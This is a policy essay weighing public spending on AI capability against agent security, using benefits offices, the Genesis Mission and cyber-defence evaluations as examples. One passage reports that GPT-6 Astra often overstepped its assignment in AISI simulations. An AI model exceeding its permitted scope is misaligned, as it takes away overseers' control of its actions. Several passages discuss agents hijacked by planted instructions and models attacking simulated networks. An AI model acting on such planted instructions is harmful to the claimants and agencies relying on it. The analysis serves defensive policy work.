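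Hegseth's view is most convincing for urgent tasks where mistakes do limited harm. In the earlier comparison of two agents, the safer one was the better purchase if a harmful failure did more damage than about 17 completed tasks were worth. An agent that translates intercepted messages during an attack may be worth using even if it makes many mistakes. But war also makes some failures more harmful, so a commander who uses the agent to translate could sensibly refuse to let it choose targets.

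### The people who lose from delay

A woman who waits two extra months for housing benefit while the benefits office tests an agent may lose her flat, and nobody will record the test as the cause. The public blames officials for an agent that wrongly stops payments but rarely for one they never bought, so officials have a reason to be too cautious. Mahmood expects agents to make federal paperwork faster and more accurate, and too much caution would delay those gains.

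The possible losses in science are larger. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order in the Federal Register, compares the programme to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and calls for agents that test hypotheses and automate research. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the aim is to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade".

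If scientific output doubles in ten years, it grows by about 7.2% a year. If a security review delayed the whole programme by three months, output at any given time would be about 1.7% lower than without the delay. For research whose results are worth $100 billion a year, that is a loss of $1.7 billion a year.

The doubling is a goal rather than a forecast. The Decoder points out that businesses still have no reliable way to measure what they gain from AI models, especially after counting the cost of training and error checking. An unreliable agent needs more error checking, so adopting a worse agent sooner may bring less of the promised benefit.

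A rough calculation for the benefits office shows when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose the office handles 1,000 claims a month, the agent would shorten each wait by 40 days, and a security test would delay its launch by three months. The test would then add 120,000 days of waiting. If each day costs a claimant $20 in hardship, the total is $2.4 million. If a successful attack would cost $30 million, the test is worth the delay only if it lowers the chance of one by at least eight percentage points.

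That is a demanding condition, and a government that ignored it could easily hurt more claimants than it protected. But during the test, the office can let the agent draft decisions for clerks to check. If drafting saves three-quarters as much time as full use would, the cost of waiting falls to $600,000, and the test needs to lower the chance of an attack by only two percentage points.

Scientific agents also differ in how much caution they need. An agent that proposes new alloys can often be wrong without doing much harm, because a laboratory will test the alloys anyway. More caution is needed with an agent that reads both outside papers and classified data, since it could leak secrets if someone hijacked it. Mahmood notes that classified systems rely heavily on isolation from outside networks and on access rules designed for people, and agents weaken both. He wants Congress to make the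 Department of Energy set security rules for the Genesis Mission's agents.

The order already requires cybersecurity standards and careful vetting of users, but it has no provision specifically about agents that follow planted instructions. Its list of topics for the annual report to the president includes research results, users and partnerships but not agent errors or security incidents, which could be added without delaying anything.

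### Capable models as a defence

Supporters of putting capability first can also argue that capability improves security. Much of the world's software contains undiscovered flaws, and attackers will soon have models that can find them. On this view, the safest course is to build stronger models quickly and let defenders use them first. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

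Defensive successes include the 43 planted flaws that systems repaired in DARPA's final and the more than a thousand serious flaws that Claude Mythos found within a month in 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on attack. The two institutes gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network whose 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best US models.

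The institutes also asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best US models gained the ability to run their own code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot had scheduled the model for public download, after which no developer can withdraw it or monitor its use. The simulated network had no human defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result from that test mostly concerns small, weakly defended companies.

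If AISI's estimate holds, attackers can therefore expect to have today's best hacking skills in four to seven months. Defenders have that long to find flaws, write repairs and install them. If the repairs are ready at the start and defenders install them on half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months, 25% of systems are still exposed after four months and 9% after seven. Installing the repairs twice as fast would cut the four-month figure to 6%, which more than makes up for having three fewer months.

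This is a good reason to give defenders early access to the strongest models and to pay for repairing and updating software. It's a weaker reason to put capability first in other purchases, such as agents for processing benefits claims, because buying the most capable agent for that work doesn't repair any software.

Finding flaws in code also does little to stop hijacking, which can work even when the code has no flaws. Capable models can help testers by writing attacks, as in Ma and colleagues' experiments, but a fraudster can use the same method.

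An agency buying agents for cyber defence has good reason to weight capability heavily, because a weak agent will miss flaws that an attacker finds. It also has to control what the agent can access, since GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models at hacking, often overstepped its assignment in AISI's simulations.

### Bringing protection forward

Whether capability helps defenders more than attackers depends heavily on timing. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even if people can't prevent a dangerous technology, they may be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive. He concluded that governments should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them.

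Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development*. They distinguish safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous, from defensive technologies, which limit the harm it can do, and from substitutes, which provide similar benefits with less risk. For the benefits office, a safety technology would be a way to train models to ignore planted instructions. A defensive technology would be a payment system that blocks transfers to unfamiliar bank accounts. A substitute might be an ordinary program that calculates entitlements by fixed rules and so wouldn't follow planted instructions.

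According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the policy depends on being able to foresee which technologies will raise or lower risk and to change how soon those technologies arrive. They argue that both are sometimes possible, and that the policy can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

The main objection to putting security first is that funders can't tell protective research from risky research. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, could help someone remove a backdoor or build a stronger model. A tool that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. If funders favor security, researchers also have a reason to describe whatever they already do as security.

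Research that advances both capability and protection can still help, if it brings protection forward by more than it brings the corresponding risk forward. Suppose agents will be capable enough to run a payment system 18 months before anyone can make them resistant to hijacking. A project that brings the protection forward by six months and the capability forward by one month shortens the dangerous period from 18 months to 13. The funder has to judge which effect is larger, but that is easier than finding research with no effect on capability.

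Ren and colleagues' work on safety benchmarks offers a partial check. If progress on a proposed measure closely follows general capability, as it did for the Brier score, companies will probably make that progress anyway by building stronger models. Public money does more for measures that don't follow capability, such as resistance to hijacking in the competition data. However, a project that improves resistance to attack might also give developers a new training method, which the check wouldn't detect.

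Judging a project by what it will deliver is also easier than judging a whole field. A regularly updated collection of hijacking attacks, separate channels for instructions and data, and a payment system that checks account numbers all mainly protect people, while a larger general-purpose model mainly adds capability. Funders will often be wrong about projects in between, such as those in interpretability, but they could spend most of the money on the clearer cases until those run out.

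### Universities and the marginal dollar

Universities make a separate case for public spending on capability. Private companies own nearly all US computing power, so academics can't train a leading model or check many of the companies' claims. They argue that without public computing, promising ideas that don't suit a company's plans will go untested, and students will learn AI only from companies that want to hire them.

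CSIS notes that after the Second World War, federal agencies paid for the first AI program, the first chatbot and early systems for medical diagnosis, long before companies could profit from such work. If governments stopped funding capability research because companies now spend so much on it, they could therefore cut off the source of future advances.

This is a strong argument for shared computing and basic research, but not for training another large model with public money. It also doesn't require governments to put capability first. The same computers can train a scientific model and run thousands of test attacks on an agent, and a government could reserve part of their time for security work. CSIS itself lists interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy among the subjects that offer companies limited short-term returns.

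The best reason to spend the next public dollar on security is that so much private money already goes into AI. An extra $30 million would add less than 0.03% to the $109 billion that private investors put into US AI in 2024. If the world spends $300 million a year on agent security, an invented but plausible figure, the same $30 million would increase that spending by 10%.

Suppose returns diminish so that, within each field, a 1% increase in spending always brings the same benefit, however much the field already receives. The next dollar is then better spent on capability only if a 1% increase in capability spending brings more than about 360 times the benefit of a 1% increase in security spending. Even if only a tenth of the $109 billion is research, the ratio would still have to exceed about 36.

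Capability might be worth that much more, since it could bring new medicines as well as faster paperwork. But there are signs of diminishing returns. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) observes that American companies have far more resources than Chinese ones and still can't pull away from them. Distillation may explain part of this, in which case more public money for capability would partly benefit China too.

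The Pentagon already relies on private investment for capability, and Hegseth's strategy is to draw on "the hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" in American AI. It would be consistent for the department to let investors pay for better models and spend more of its own research money on making them safe for military use.

The marginal argument doesn't apply to capabilities that companies neglect. A model that predicts the behaviour of a rare material may have few paying customers, however much investors spend on chatbots and coding agents. Much of the Genesis Mission concerns science of this kind. The government should justify the mission's budget by the value of that science, and the size of the private AI industry is no reason to cut it.

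### Security that speeds adoption

Security research may also speed up the gains in capability that it was meant to balance. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method made models better at following instructions and then helped turn them into popular products such as ChatGPT. Supporters of putting capability first can conclude that security doesn't need separate funding, because useful security work is already part of building a better product. People who fear rapid progress may instead conclude that funding security is self-defeating.

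The second worry is partly justified because safer agents will get more work. Suppose an agent seriously harms 1% of 10,000 claimants, or 100 people. If research cuts the rate to 0.2% and the office responds by giving the agent 100,000 claims, the agent will seriously harm 200 people. Total harm rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

That may be acceptable, since the agent also completes ten times as many claims, and clerks would have made mistakes on some of them. It becomes a bad outcome when the office also gives the agent more dangerous work, such as changing bank details, because it did well at summarising files. If the office sets a separate minimum requirement for each kind of task, it can expand safe uses without automatically expanding the others.

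Mahmood welcomes the acceleration. He argues that distrust slows agencies down, and as evidence he quotes CAISI's statement that security concerns about agents "hinder adoption today" and reports that the Labor Department's chief AI officer thinks agents need stronger protection than other AI tools.

His evidence is mostly what officials and organisations say about their own reasons, and he gives no figure for how much of the delay comes from security. He also blames a risk-averse culture, which might keep officials cautious even about a very secure agent. Anthropic's reported twentyfold growth in federal civilian agencies suggests that adoption can grow quickly despite unsolved security problems, but that figure doesn't separate agents from chatbots. Offices may be adopting chatbots while holding back agents that can move money.

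### What slows agencies down

Other official accounts give more weight to procedure and staff. In the June memorandum, Trump blames "undue bureaucracy" and dependence on single vendors. Hegseth's list of obstacles includes data sharing, contracting and hiring as well as security approvals and testing. The difficulties officials described to GAO in 2025 were also mostly about rules, staff and money.

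These accounts make it unlikely that security is the only cause, but they can't establish which cause is largest. Procurement and skills appear as causes in several of them. Security probably matters more for an agent that can release payments than for the chatbots and writing tools that agencies mostly had in mind in 2025.

"Security" can also refer to two different causes of delay. An office may hold back because the agent is easy to hijack, or because approval takes months even for a good product. A better agent solves only the first problem, and a new test could make the second worse. When Mahmood calls for stronger security and Hegseth for fewer barriers, they may be describing different causes of the same delay.

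Agencies could measure how much time better security would save by recording how long each purchase spends at each stage. Suppose an office needs five months to agree a contract, four for security approval and three to train staff. If the stages follow one another, a perfectly secure agent that needed no approval would be ready for use after eight months instead of twelve. If approval runs alongside the contract talks, the office waits eight months either way, so better security saves no time.

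Security requirements can speed up adoption if offices share a test, even where paperwork is the main problem. If ten offices each spend four months approving the same agent, the reviews take 40 months of work. A four-month central test, followed by a two-week check of access and logs in each office, would reduce that to nine months. The first office would wait two weeks longer, but each later one could start about three and a half months sooner.
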